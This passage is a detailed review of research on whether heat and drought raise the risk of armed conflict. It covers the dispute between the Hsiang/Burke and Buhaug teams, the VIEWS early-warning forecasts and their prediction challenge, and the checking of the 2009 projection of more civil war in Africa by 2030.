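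To compare the modern studies, they expressed each effect per standard deviation of the weather, which is how much a place's weather usually varies around its own average. For each standard deviation towards hotter, drier or more extreme conditions, the median increase was 4 per cent for violence between individuals and 14 per cent for conflict between groups. When they gave more precise studies more weight, the average increases were 2.3 and 11.1 per cent. For temperature alone, the weighted average for group conflict was 13.2 per cent.

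These are relative increases. If 50 districts in 1,000 have a conflict in a normal year, a rise of 13.2 per cent means about 57 do in a hot year.

The best argument for a causal effect is that warmer conditions went with more conflict in all 27 modern estimates for temperature, including some for El Niño and drought. If temperature had no effect and the estimates were independent, that would be about as likely as tossing 27 heads in a row.

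Hsiang and colleagues also answered researchers who had called weather unimportant because adding it to a model hardly improved the fit. They pointed out that population explains most of the difference in crime between New York and North Dakota, but the number of police on New York's streets can still affect crime there. The argument is sound about causes, though someone forecasting crime would still start with population.

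### The objections of 2014, and the reply

Twenty-six researchers, many of them political scientists, argued in a joint commentary that the synthesis had three faults (Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues, 2014, *One effect to rule them all?*). The first was that its studies overlapped. Of 22 modern studies of group conflict, 19 included African countries, so several counted the same wars, and the average looked more certain than it was.

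They also thought the average had little meaning, because it combined nonviolent land invasions with urban riots and civil wars, and heat waves with heavy rain. Finally, they criticised the synthesis for using one climate measure from each study, in many cases the one with the strongest effect. For example, a study of sub-Saharan Africa had found a significant effect for a drought index but none for rainfall or temperature, and only the drought index went into the average.

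Buhaug and colleagues then redid the calculation for civil conflicts alone. They included all the main climate measures in each study and looked at conflict one period, usually a year, after the weather, so that the cause came first. The median effect fell to 3.5 per cent, and the range included large effects in both directions.

Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014), in *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*, rejected all of these criticisms. They had already tested for overlap between studies, and the average effect remained statistically significant even when they assumed a correlation of 0.7 between every pair. They had also allowed the true effect to differ from study to study, and reported that it probably did.

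To test whether they had left out contrary studies, they added copies of the most negative study in their sample. With 20 copies, the average effect on group conflict was still 8.2 per cent, and it took more than 80 to make the effect statistically insignificant. But their method gives imprecise studies little weight, and their 2013 paper had described the copied study as too imprecise to rule out a large effect, so it is not surprising that they needed so many copies. The test also doesn't address the complaint that they had picked the strongest measure *within* each study.

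Hsiang and colleagues were right, however, that Buhaug and colleagues had made a statistical error by using the spread of effects across studies to judge whether the average effect differed from zero. They compared this to saying that the average age of 100 people aged 1 to 100, which is 50.5, might be 4 because one of them is 4.

The average effect can be real and still be a poor guide to any one place, so a forecaster applying it to a new country needs to know the whole spread. In the 2013 paper's estimates, the effects on group conflict ranged from a 5 per cent decrease to a 32 per cent increase per standard deviation, even after leaving out the most extreme tenth.

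Hsiang and colleagues also found coding errors in the commentary. Correcting them raised the estimated effect on conflict in the period after the weather only from 3.5 to 3.9 per cent, but made it statistically significant. The choice of period changed the estimate far more. The critics' approach gave an effect of 10 per cent when conflict was measured in the same period as the weather. The effect over both periods together was 4.1 per cent. Hsiang and colleagues described this as agreeing with their original finding, though it is less than half as large. For temperature alone, the two-period total was 11.2 per cent, much closer to the original.

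Buhaug and Nordkvelle (2014), in *Climate and conflict*, conceded a minor coding error but maintained that their main concerns still held.

### A smaller effect ten years later

The 2013 team later repeated its synthesis with many more studies. The first update, *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015), used 55 studies and found almost the same effect of temperature as the 2013 synthesis. The 2024 version, *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, reports average effects that are smaller than earlier estimates but still highly significant. Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2025), in slides presenting that work, give a median effect of temperature on group conflict of about 5 per cent per standard deviation, based on 47 studies.

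| Year | Source | What the estimate covers | Extra conflict per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Hsiang and colleagues | Group conflict, all climate measures | 11.1% |
| 2014 | Buhaug and colleagues | Civil conflict, following period | 3.5% (median) |
| 2014 | Hsiang and colleagues | The same, with errors corrected | 3.9% |
| 2014 | Hsiang and colleagues | Civil conflict, same period | 10.0% |
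| 2014 | Hsiang and colleagues | Civil conflict, both periods together | 4.1% |
| 2015 | Burke and colleagues | Group conflict, temperature | 11.3% |
| 2025 | Burke and colleagues | Group conflict, temperature | About 5% (median) |

Early estimates in a new field often shrink as evidence accumulates, partly because striking results are easier to publish. The 2013 paper checked for this bias and found no systematic sign that it was strong. The new figure is roughly half the old one, which suggests the critics were right that the first estimate was too high. But it comes from more than twice as many studies and is still clearly above zero, so it is hard to argue that the evidence is simply inconclusive.

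The increase in conflict implied for 2050 has shrunk even more than the estimated effect of heat. In 2013, Hsiang and colleagues expected almost all inhabited places to warm by at least two standard deviations by 2050, and some tropical ones by more than four. At 13.2 per cent more group conflict per standard deviation, warming of two to four standard deviations implies an increase of 26 to 53 per cent. *Climate change and conflict*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's summary of the new synthesis, projects an increase of 4.9 to 9.8 per cent by 2050. At about 5 per cent per standard deviation, that corresponds to only one or two standard deviations of warming. The projection is about a fifth of what the 2013 figures implied, and the smaller effect of heat explains only part of the drop.

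Any such multiplication goes beyond the data. If temperatures follow a bell curve, a place is two standard deviations hotter than its average in only about one year in 44, and almost never four standard deviations hotter. Few of the studies can have observed what people do in such heat, let alone when every year is that hot.

The evidence on whether people adapt is mixed. Burke and colleagues report that studies covering longer periods tend to find larger effects, which suggests that people don't automatically get used to a warmer climate. The 2013 synthesis also found little sign that people in hot places cope better with hot spells. But *Will Wealth Weaken Weather Wars?* (Burke, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) found that in Africa between 1989 and 2019, higher temperatures raised the risk of conflict much less in countries with higher national income, so past effects will overstate future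 ones if African countries grow richer.

Public policy can also weaken the link. According to the summary of the new synthesis, bad monsoons raised rebel violence less in India after the government guaranteed rural jobs, and rainfall had less effect on violence in Indonesia where farmers had irrigation. In Mexico, cash payments to poor families weakened the effect of heat on murders, but the effect returned to its original level over the next five years. These results suggest that weather leads to violence partly by reducing incomes. Lost income is unlikely to be the only cause, because an earlier Indian study found that poor rains led to riots even in districts where dams supplied farms with water.

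### What the rival experts could agree on

For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Mach and colleagues recruited 11 experts who had disagreed in print, including Burke and Buhaug. They interviewed each expert at length, asked for numerical estimates, and brought the group together to discuss them.

The experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries, but their best estimates of the share of conflict risk it had influenced over the past century ranged from 3 to 20 per cent. On average, they put the chance that climate change would substantially increase the risk of conflict at about 13 per cent with 2°C of warming and 26 per cent with 4°C. They considered other causes far more important. Inside Climate News names economic development, state capability and inequality between groups.

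Burke and Buhaug both signed this statement, which shows that the dispute is mainly about the size of the effect and the conditions under which it occurs. The estimates are the opinions of experts who had read the same disputed studies. Nobody can check whether 3 or 20 per cent is closer, because nobody can count the wars that climate "influenced".

### Looking where the wars are

The studies behind these opinions may not cover a representative set of places. In *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research* (2018), Adams, Ide and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that researchers tend to choose places that are already violent and convenient to study, with little regard for exposure to climate risk.

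If 100 districts are in drought and 6 of them have fighting, a researcher who visits only those 6 will see drought wherever there is fighting, and will learn nothing about how the other 94 stayed peaceful. Comparing the same place in wet and dry years avoids part of this problem. A study that does this for Kenya can correctly measure the effect of drought there, but its findings may not apply to Bolivia.

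Michelini (2025), in *Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk*, examined which conditions make drought more likely to lead to conflict, and whether they do so everywhere. Earlier studies had usually tested one or two conditions at a time, such as ethnic divisions or infant mortality. Michelini tested 66 characteristics of places, using 1991 to 2015 data on droughts and on conflict events recorded by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. Drought was defined as conditions at least one standard deviation drier than normal for the place and season.

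He divided the world into grid cells and repeated the analysis for eight regions, three types of conflict, four cell sizes and 14 combinations of time period and delay. That makes 1,344 versions, though he could not run many of them because they contained too few conflicts. Repeating the analysis guards against reporting only a version that happens to give a striking result.

He tested whether drought affected the chance of any conflict occurring at all with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how the effect of drought differs between kinds of places. About a quarter of the versions of the analysis showed differences that were significant at the 10 per cent level, compared with about a tenth expected by chance. This is modest evidence that drought starts conflicts in some settings but not in others.

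He used a two-part model for the number of deaths. The first part estimates whether conflict can occur in a place, and the second estimates how many people die if it can. In nearly every version of this model, the effect of drought varied from place to place.

Only a place's existing risk of conflict, meaning how likely it was to have a conflict without a drought, explained this variation with any consistency. Michelini estimated this risk from the place's other characteristics and its history of conflict. It significantly changed the effect of drought on deaths in 17.7 per cent of the versions, and no other characteristic did so in more than 10 per cent. When he left existing risk out, population, farming and globalisation became more prominent, which suggests that they matter mostly because they make a place prone to conflict even without drought.

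Even so, in more than four-fifths of the versions, existing risk did not significantly influence drought's effect on deaths. Typically, each additional percentage point of risk raised that effect by only 0.25 percentage points. If a drought adds nothing to the death toll where the risk of conflict is 5 per cent, it would add about 5 per cent where the risk is 25 per cent. In a quarter of the estimates, higher risk went with a smaller effect. Michelini concludes that drought plays only a small role in armed conflict overall.

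The study covers only drought, and the evidence of an effect is stronger for heat. It provides little evidence about the most peaceful regions, because the versions with too few conflicts dropped out. Its results are consistent with the finding that wealth protects African countries, since poverty is one of the things that make a place prone to conflict. A government that reduces poverty or settles an old grievance may make the next drought less dangerous, even without planning for drought.

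## Does adding climate data improve conflict forecasts?

A forecaster can find most places at high risk of conflict without weather data, by looking at where people were killed recently. Climate data improve a forecast only if they add predictive information to that record, and several research teams have tested whether they do.

### How an early-warning system works

VIEWS, the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, is one of the leading public systems for forecasting armed conflict. Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) lead it jointly, and Uppsala says it makes monthly predictions up to three years ahead. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the project's funders, the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts, though PRIO rarely learns how. PRIO is also working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on insurance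 against food crises caused by conflict. The aim is for the forecasts to feed into decisions automatically, as far as feasible.

VIEWS makes a separate forecast for each country and month, such as Mali in March. It also makes a monthly forecast for each cell in a grid of squares half a degree wide, or about 55 km near the equator. Africa and the Middle East contain 13,110 of these cells, so a year of cell forecasts for that region includes more than 157,000 predictions.

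VIEWS uses predictors that cover past violence, population, geography, natural resources, the economy, climate and vegetation. It also uses data such as infant mortality, women's political power and ACLED's event records. The system combines several models into an ensemble. If one model predicts 10 deaths, another 20 and a third 60, the simplest ensemble would forecast their average, 30. This often works better than relying on one model, because the models' errors differ.

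A forecast that gives only a single number can hide the most important risk, a small chance of many deaths. An average forecast of 1.2 deaths could mean that one or two people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 1 per cent chance that 120 people do. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) therefore argue for forecasting the whole distribution of possible death tolls, rather than the single number that most existing systems had given.

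*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that forecasts conflict deaths in two steps. It first estimates the chance that anyone will be killed in a given cell and month. It then uses only past cases with deaths to estimate how many people would die if anyone did. The forecast consists of 1,000 possible death tolls. If the chance of any deaths is 3 per cent, 30 of these come from the second step and the other 970 are zeros.

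### Why past violence is so hard to beat

*The Currents of Conflict* uses average precision to compare how accurate VIEWS is with different groups of predictors. Suppose an analyst ranks every cell in every month from most to least dangerous and works down the list. Precision is the share of cases so far in which conflict occurred. Average precision is the average of that share, taken each time the analyst reaches a case where conflict occurred. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the base rate.

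According to *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), a bare version of VIEWS scored 0.049. Adding the history of conflict raised this to 0.225, and then adding social and natural geography raised it only to 0.227. The full ensemble scored 0.277. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a model that uses only the pattern of past violence in space and time. HydraNet had a higher average precision than the full 2020 version of VIEWS for all three of Uppsala's types of violence.

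Past violence is a strong predictor of conflict, according to the economists Mueller and Rauh (2022) and others cited by Mittermaier and colleagues. One reason is that wars tend to continue or restart in the same places. Another is that most other data change too slowly. A country's terrain doesn't change from month to month and its national income barely does, so these can help identify which countries are dangerous, but not in which months. Local data that do change monthly often don't exist or arrive too late. Mittermaier and colleagues add that past violence probably also reflects unmeasured causes, such as an armed group's motives.

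Conflict history gives little warning of a place's first outbreak of violence. Such outbreaks are very rare, so models have few examples to learn from. Uppsala's data show no deaths from state-based conflict in 87 per cent of country-months and about 99 per cent of cell-months.

Even a large improvement in knowledge may have limited practical use when events are this rare. Suppose there are 50 outbreaks in 100,000 peaceful cell-months, and a model identifies 1,000 of these cell-months where the risk is ten times the average. Only 5 of the 1,000 would have an outbreak, and the model would miss the other 45 outbreaks.

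In one example from Mittermaier and colleagues, their model gave 1,000 possible outcomes for a cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border. More than 99 per cent of those outcomes were zero deaths, but a significant number of people died there. The model also gave false alarms, typically in quiet cells close to active fighting. It was better at predicting where people would die than when.

VIEWS had already run into this problem in an earlier competition, which asked researchers to forecast changes in the number of deaths. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reports that even sophisticated models failed to predict rising tensions, the spread of fighting to distant regions, and de-escalation. On common measures, most entries were less accurate than a forecast of no change.

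### The 2023/24 challenge

The VIEWS team organised a second competition, for forecasts of the whole distribution of deaths in state-based conflict. Thirteen teams entered 24 models. They submitted their forecasts by 23 June 2024 for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data that ended in April 2024. Nobody could adjust a model to fit the outcome, so this is a better test than the hindcasts common in this field. The teams also submitted hindcasts for 2018 to 2023, because a single year contains few new wars.

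The organisers chose the CRPS as the main measure. It compares the whole forecast distribution with what happened, and a lower score is better. Hegre and colleagues illustrate it with two forecasts. Forecast A gives a 90 per cent chance of no deaths and a 10 per cent chance of 101. Forecast B gives even chances of no deaths and 120 deaths. A scores 1.01 if nobody dies and 81.81 if 101 people die, while B scores 30 in both cases. Over one case of each kind, B, the more pessimistic forecast, has the better average.

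In reality, peaceful months are far more common. If 101 people die in only one case out of 100, A averages 1.82 and B still averages 30. Predicting zero every time would score 1.01, better than both. A forecaster who knew the true odds and always gave a 1 per cent chance of 101 deaths would score 1.00, only 1 per cent better than always predicting zero. So with rare events, a small difference in the score can reflect a real difference in knowledge.

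The organisers also used two other measures. For a version of the log score, they sorted death tolls into 11 bands, such as 0, 1–2 and 101–250, and scored each forecast only on the share of its possible outcomes in the correct band. A forecast with half its outcomes in that band scores about 1, and one with none there scores about 10. The interval score is the width of the forecast's 90 per cent range, plus a penalty of 20 times any distance by which the actual number falls outside it. A range of 0 to 50 deaths scores 50 if 30 people die, but 650 if 80 people die.

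The benchmarks are much simpler than the entries. The table gives their average CRPS for the hindcast years, 2018 to 2023.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Countries | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zero | Nobody dies | 56.84 | 0.45 |
| Last month | The latest monthly death toll, with some random variation | 158.16 | 2.15 |
| Conflictology | Each of the last 12 monthly death tolls is equally likely | 49.36 | 0.51 |
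| Conflictology with neighbours | The same, including adjoining cells | – | 0.45 |
| World history | Random monthly death tolls from the past 20 years, from anywhere | 56.17 | 0.45 |

Conflictology was the best benchmark for countries overall, but in 2022 the world-history forecast, which is much the same for Norway as for Ethiopia, scored slightly better.

The last-month benchmark did worst, mainly because of 2023, when it scored 679 for countries. Its forecast for every month of 2023 was the number of deaths recorded in October 2022. The poor score was probably due to the war in Ethiopia, which was extremely deadly that October and largely ended with a peace agreement in November.

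In February 2025, with several months of outcomes known, PRIO reported that Conflictology, a simple list of the past year's deaths, was ahead of all 24 entries in the rankings for countries and grid cells. The closest entry for countries was a model by Randahl and Vegelius that treats conflict as a series of changes between conditions such as peace and war. The closest for grid cells were the tree-based models by Mittermaier and colleagues.

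The organisers added Conflictology on the scoring committee's advice after the challenge had begun, so it was not an official benchmark. Drauz and Becker had already entered a model based on the same idea. In a preprint written before the outcomes were known, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) noted that this model, by design, could not predict any change in trend. Another entry could not predict outbreaks, also by design. These models can still score well, because in most places next month's conflict resembles the past year's.

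After the forecast period, the models by Mittermaier and colleagues ranked first among all entries for grid cells. That ranking does not show whether they had also overtaken Conflictology. In the hindcasts, their main model had a better CRPS than every benchmark in all six years. Its average was about 0.436, which was 2.6 per cent better than the best benchmark's 0.448. The improvement was about 10 per cent in 2018, but less than half a per cent in 2021 and 2022, when the average number of deaths per cell was far higher.

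Mittermaier and colleagues used simulated data to interpret these small gains, and concluded that they probably reflect sizeable differences in forecast quality. Their models also clearly outperformed the benchmarks in the subset of countries and years with some violence. Their defence of the small gains is fair, because even perfect knowledge of the odds improves the score only a little in the example above. The size of the wars also affects the score. Across the hindcast years, the main model's CRPS rose and fell almost exactly with the number of people killed.

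A few wars therefore strongly influence a ranking of countries based on one year. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which tests a new forecasting model against VIEWS, counts conflict deaths in 77 countries between August 2024 and July 2025. Ukraine had 57,166 deaths, more than three times as many as Israel and Palestine together, which came next. A model that slightly underestimated deaths in Ukraine every month could lose more points there than it gained by correctly predicting several small rebellions.

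The challenge was not designed to test climate data. The organisers supplied about 100 predictors, including measures of climate and vegetation, and Mittermaier and colleagues used all of them in their forecasts for grid cells. Their good results don't show how much the climate data contributed. But if climate data greatly improved conflict forecasts, we would expect models that use it to do much better than a list of last year's deaths, and they had not done so by the halfway point of the challenge.

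### Two direct tests that found no gain

A direct test requires two forecasts that differ only in whether they use climate data. Michelini, Sedova and colleagues (2023) ran this test for mainland Africa between 1994 and 2012 in *Extreme weather impacts do not improve conflict predictions in Africa*. They used data on the effects of extreme weather (droughts, floods, tropical cyclones and losses of crop production) rather than rainfall and temperature alone. This gave climate data a better chance of improving the forecasts, since a failed harvest affects people more directly than a dry month.

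On their own, the weather impacts predicted conflict modestly well, but socio-economic conditions and the history of conflict predicted it better. When Michelini and colleagues added the weather impacts to a model that already included those factors and the quality of government, the forecasts did not improve. This was partly because severe weather impacts overlapped geographically with certain economic and political conditions that the model already included.

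The conflict data in such studies come mostly from news reports and can miss small local disputes. In *Weather Variability and Conflict Forecasts*, Linke, Witmer and O'Loughlin (2022) instead used a 2018 survey that asked 1,400 Kenyans about two types of conflict. They tried to predict the answers from an identical survey of the same areas in 2014. They started with 29 facts about the respondents and their surroundings, then added data on weather and vegetation health.

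Linke and colleagues expected the environmental data to help because so many Kenyans depend on farming, but the forecasts did not improve. Models with only environmental data fitted worst. This is useful evidence because the study used a different kind of conflict data and a much more local approach, and still reached the same result. But it covers only one country and one pair of years, so it could have missed an effect that appears only in an exceptional drought.

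### How a real cause can fail to improve a forecast

These results are consistent with the evidence that heat and drought raise the risk of conflict, since a real effect can be too small to improve a forecast much. Data on past violence may also already reflect part of the effect, which leaves less for climate data to add.

Suppose a region has 1,000 districts, and 200 of them are in the second year of a drought. Last year, 100 districts had fighting. Of these, 40 are in the drought area, partly because the first dry year helped start some of the fighting and partly because the dry districts are poor. This year's outcomes are as follows.

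| District | Number | Districts with fighting this year | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting last year, drought | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Fighting last year, no drought | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Peaceful last year, drought | 160 | 10 | 6.25% |
| Peaceful last year, no drought | 740 | 37 | 5% |

If we also assume that drought is the only reason the risks differ within each pair of rows, then this year's drought caused 6 of the 111 conflicts. Without it, there would have been 24 conflicts instead of 28 in the first row and 8 instead of 10 in the third.

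The Brier score, the average squared error of the forecast probabilities, measures how much each piece of information helps a forecaster who knows all these risks.

| What the forecaster knows | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Only the overall risk, 11.1% | 0.0987 |
| Drought | 0.0971 |
| Last year's fighting | 0.0676 |
| Last year's fighting and drought | 0.0673 |

Drought raises the risk of fighting by a sixth in districts that had fighting last year and by a quarter in the rest. A forecaster who looks only at drought could conclude that it doubles the risk, because 19 per cent of the dry districts have fighting, compared with about 9 per cent of the others. Most of that gap exists because a larger share of the dry districts had fighting last year.

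Data on last year's fighting improve the forecast score by nearly a third. Adding drought data to that forecast improves the score by only 0.4 per cent, partly because last year's fighting already reflects the first year of the drought. In the 900 districts that were peaceful last year, where a warning would be most useful, the drought data improve the score by about 0.05 per cent.

The example assumes that the forecaster knows exactly how drought changes the risk in each kind of district. A real model has to learn this from past cases. Mittermaier (2026) points out in *The role of theory in conflict prediction* that a forecast depends on patterns that hold across places and times. If drought raises the risk in some countries and lowers it in others, or if its effect takes one year in some places and four in others, a model may not be able to learn the effect, even if it is important. If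 the model learns the wrong effect, the climate data will make its forecasts worse.

### Where climate data did seem to help

van Weezel (2018), in *Apocalypse Now?*, found a clear improvement in Africa by asking a different question. He thought that annual weather was a poor stand-in for climate change, which is gradual, and that people may not start fighting as soon as the weather turns bad. He therefore divided the continent into about 2,500 cells, each roughly 110 km wide, and calculated how much the average temperature and rainfall had changed between 1989–2002 and 2003–2017. He then tried to explain which cells had any armed conflict in the later period.

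The risk of conflict in a cell was 31 per cent higher at a high value of warming than at a low one, while changes in rainfall made no discernible difference. Adding the climate variables raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure closely related to average precision, from 0.51 to 0.58. A random ranking would have scored about 0.25, because roughly a quarter of the cells had conflict.

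That gain is much larger than the other studies would lead us to expect, but the test was also much easier. Van Weezel used leave-one-out validation, which fits the model to all the cells except one, predicts that cell, and repeats this for every cell. So when the model predicts conflict in a cell in 2003–2017, it has already been fitted to conflicts in other cells from the same years. It also uses the actual temperatures of those years, which a forecaster in 2002 could only have estimated from a climate projection.

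Nearby cells also have similar temperatures and are often part of the same war. Northern Nigeria and the Horn of Africa both warmed more than most of the continent, and both had long insurgencies in the later period. A model trained on dozens of cells in northern Nigeria with strong warming and conflict can easily predict conflict in another cell there. It might do this even if the warming had nothing to do with the insurgency, because the amount of warming helps to identify the region. A harder test would leave all of Nigeria out of the training data, or train the model on one period and predict the next.

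The model also used less information about past violence than a system like VIEWS does. It included only whether a cell had any conflict between 1989 and 2002, and how many of its neighbours did. A cell with one deadly clash in 1990 therefore counted the same as one with ten years of war, which left more for the temperature data to explain. Michelini and colleagues predicted conflict year by year, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Long-term warming may help show which parts of Africa are prone to conflict over 15 years, even if this year's weather doesn't help predict where fighting will occur next year.

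There is also some evidence that environmental data matter more for new conflicts. *Leveraging Water Data in a Machine Learning–Based Model for Forecasting Violent Conflict*, published by the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, describes a model that predicts whether a place will have at least ten conflict deaths in the next 12 months. It reports that the model captures 86 per cent of future conflicts but that half of its alarms are false. If there were 100 conflicts, the model would issue about 172 alarms, 86 of them false.

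Measures of water were correlated with conflict in the WRI data but had little influence on the model's predictions. They became more important when the researchers lowered the threshold for deaths or looked only at emerging conflicts. This makes sense, because past violence is least informative in places where it is just beginning. But a predictor can become more important to a model without making its forecasts much more accurate, especially if the other predictors became less useful.

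In Michelini's later study of drought, his predictions of the number of deaths improved when he let the effect of drought vary with a place's existing risk of conflict, but not when he let it vary with other local conditions. Drought data may therefore also be of limited use for judging how deadly fighting could become in a place that is already dangerous. An average score over all places is a poor test of whether climate data helps predict the first deaths in a peaceful district, because the many quiet months and a few large wars dominate the score. Peaceful districts have to be scored separately, and they will provide few outbreaks to learn from.

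## What do long-range projections of conflict say, and can the oldest be checked?

Most projections of climate and conflict run to 2050 or later, so nobody can compare them with events yet. One well-known projection ends sooner, in 2030. In *Warming Increases Risk of Civil War in Africa* (2009), Satyanath, Burke and colleagues projected that rising temperatures would by then increase civil war in sub-Saharan Africa by roughly 54 per cent and cause 393,000 more battle deaths.

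### From hot years to 393,000 deaths

They began by estimating how temperature affected civil wars in Africa between 1981 and 2002. They counted a country as at war in any year with more than 1,000 battle deaths, and compared each country with itself after allowing for its long-run trends. *Climate and Civil War* (Burke, Dykema and colleagues, 2010), a follow-up by the same five researchers, reproduces the result. The chance of war was 4.3 percentage points higher in a year 1°C hotter than the trend and 1.3 points higher the year after, a total of 5.6 points. The same-year estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about zero to 8.6 points.

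They then took temperature projections from 20 climate models, which showed a little over 1°C of warming by 2030 compared with 1990, according to the press release *Climate change could boost incidence of civil war in Africa* (2009). Multiplying the warming by 5.6 gives an increase of about 6 percentage points. That is a relative rise of roughly 54 per cent if about 11 per cent of countries would otherwise be at war in a given year.

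The death toll also depends on the assumption that future wars will be as deadly as recent ones. If the added risk rises evenly from zero in 1990 to 6 percentage points in 2030, it averages 3 points over the 40 years. Across 40 countries, that adds 48 years of war, so 393,000 deaths works out to about 8,000 per year of war.

The press release described an increase of over 50 per cent "within the next two decades", so the starting date is easy to miss. But if the increase began in 1990 and was steady, nearly half of it should already have happened by 2009.

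The riskiest step is the multiplication, which treats a lasting rise of one degree like a single year one degree hotter than the trend. Van Weezel measured gradual warming instead and found that areas with conflict in 2003–2017 had warmed by an average of 0.46 standard deviations since 1989–2002, compared with 0.40 in peaceful areas. The gap of 0.06 is small compared with the variation within each group, which was about 0.15.

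### Buhaug's objections and the reply

Buhaug (2010), in *Climate Not to Blame for African Civil Wars*, tried many other models and measures of drought, heat and war. He concluded that climate variability is a poor predictor of armed conflict, and that political exclusion, weak economies and the end of the Cold War explain the wars better. He objected that the 2009 study counted only the largest wars and that its result depended on including a constant for each country. According to a summary in *The Effects of Temperature on Political Violence*, he also pointed out that war and temperature had both increased in the two decades studied, but conflict became less common after 2000 while Africa kept warming.

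The five researchers replied in their working paper and in a letter, *Climate robustly linked to African civil war* (Burke, Miguel and colleagues, 2010). They were largely right about method. Some of Buhaug's models left out the constant for each country and others held income fixed, and either choice can distort the estimated effect of heat.

Their own checks, however, show how much the estimate depends on the data. The table gives the effect of a 1°C rise in temperature on the chance of war, in percentage points.

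| Data used | Same year | Following year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, 1981–2002 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| Updated war data, three more countries | 3.5 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Updated war data, Buhaug's climate data | 7.3 | 5.7 | 13.0 |
| All conflicts with more than 25 deaths | 1.4 | −1.8 | −0.4 |
| Alternative climate data, 1981–2002 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Alternative climate data, 2003–2008 | −1.2 | −2.4 | −3.6 |

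Burke and colleagues thought that the result with Buhaug's climate data strengthened their case. But Buhaug had used the same temperature records and replaced only the rainfall data, which also removed about a tenth of the country-years. The estimate more than doubled after this change, so it is not very firm. If the 2009 calculation had used the larger estimate, it would have projected an increase in conflict of well over 100 per cent by 2030.

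The effect disappears when smaller conflicts are included. The researchers replied that large wars do the most damage, and that heat may turn small wars into large ones by making it easier for rebels to recruit people who have lost their farm income. That is plausible, but it means the projection covers only large wars, although the researchers described it as an increase in "armed conflict".

The last row matters most because the projection assumed that the effect of heat would stay the same until 2030, and it seems to have changed before the paper was published. In 2003–2008, hotter years did not bring more war. Six years is a short period, but the 95 per cent interval for the same-year effect, from about −5 to +2.6 points, doesn't include the earlier estimate of 4.2. Burke and colleagues agreed that the relationship had weakened substantially. They suggested that faster economic growth,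 more democracy and more peacekeeping might be responsible, but did not know whether the change would last.

Defense One's *Climate Change Is Increasing the Risk of War in Africa* (2016) still quoted the 54 per cent figure, alongside Carleton and Hsiang's newer estimate that warming since 1980 had already raised the risk of conflict in Africa by 11 per cent. The newer estimate uses data from the 2009 study, so it isn't independent support.

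### What the wars since then can show

Different measures of war in Africa suggest different trends. The number of large wars fell in the first years of this century. But ACLED recorded 3,969 battles in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, up 132 per cent from 1,709 in 2000, according to *Modeling analysis of armed conflict risk in sub-Saharan Africa, 2000–2019*. Ethiopia and Sudan have both had very deadly wars since 2019.

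The ACLED count includes battles in which nobody died, so it can't be compared directly with the projection. Some of the increase may reflect fuller news coverage.

Even a perfect count of large wars would not be enough to test the projection either, because it was about how much warming would increase war. If 17 per cent of countries are at war in 2030, up 54 per cent from 11 per cent, warming could be the reason, but new insurgencies and coups unrelated to warming could have produced the same rise. If only 8 per cent are at war, the projection could still be right, provided that growth and peacekeeping would have cut the figure to about 5 per cent without the warming.

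The number of wars is also small. In a region of 45 countries, a risk of 11 per cent means about five wars at a time, and 17 per cent means seven or eight. Even if the risk had stayed at 11 per cent, there would be seven or more wars in over a fifth of years, assuming wars were independent of one another.

Researchers can check whether hot years kept bringing more war after the study period, and in the first six years they did not. The later research described above found that the average effect of heat on conflict was about half as large as first thought, and weaker in richer African countries. The projected 54 per cent increase is therefore probably too high, though researchers won't be able to tell by how much from the number of wars in 2030.

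### Projections in which society changes too

The 2009 calculation changed only the temperature. Later projections usually draw on the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), five storylines about how the world might develop, with figures for population, education and income. Researchers can combine the SSPs with representative concentration pathways (RCPs), which describe future levels of greenhouse gases. RCP 2.6 stands for low emissions and RCP 8.5 for very high ones.

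*Forecasting Civil Conflict along the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Hegre, Buhaug and colleagues, 2016) projected the yearly amount of conflict from 2014 to 2100 along all five pathways. Projected risk fell most in the pathways with high investment in broad social development, especially in the least developed countries. The sustainable pathway was as peaceful as the one that follows conventional economic growth. Climate enters the study only through the storylines, with no projections of heat or rain, so the differences between pathways come from assumptions about development. The study therefore can't rule out an effect of emissions on peace.

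Witmer, Linke and colleagues, in *Subnational violent conflict forecasts for sub-Saharan Africa, 2015–65, using climate-sensitive models* (2017), added temperature as a predictor. They divided the region into 2,062 cells and used monthly records of violent events from 1980 to 2012, including riots and attacks on civilians as well as battles. They accounted for the growth of news coverage. They dropped rainfall because it had no clear effect, then projected violence under five scenarios.

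| Scenario | Population growth | Political rights | Emissions | Violence by 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, optimistic | Low | Improve | RCP 2.6 | Declines |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Medium | Stay the same | RCP 4.5 | Rises moderately |
| SSP3, pessimistic | High | Worsen | RCP 8.5 | Triples |
| SSP4, inequality | High | Stay the same | RCP 4.5 | Rises sharply |
| SSP5, contrasting growths | Low | Improve | RCP 8.5 | Declines |

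SSP1 and SSP5 differ only in emissions, and their results are similar. Witmer and colleagues also started from SSP1 and changed one assumption at a time. Worse political rights increased projected violence the most. Faster population growth also clearly increased it, but higher emissions made little difference.

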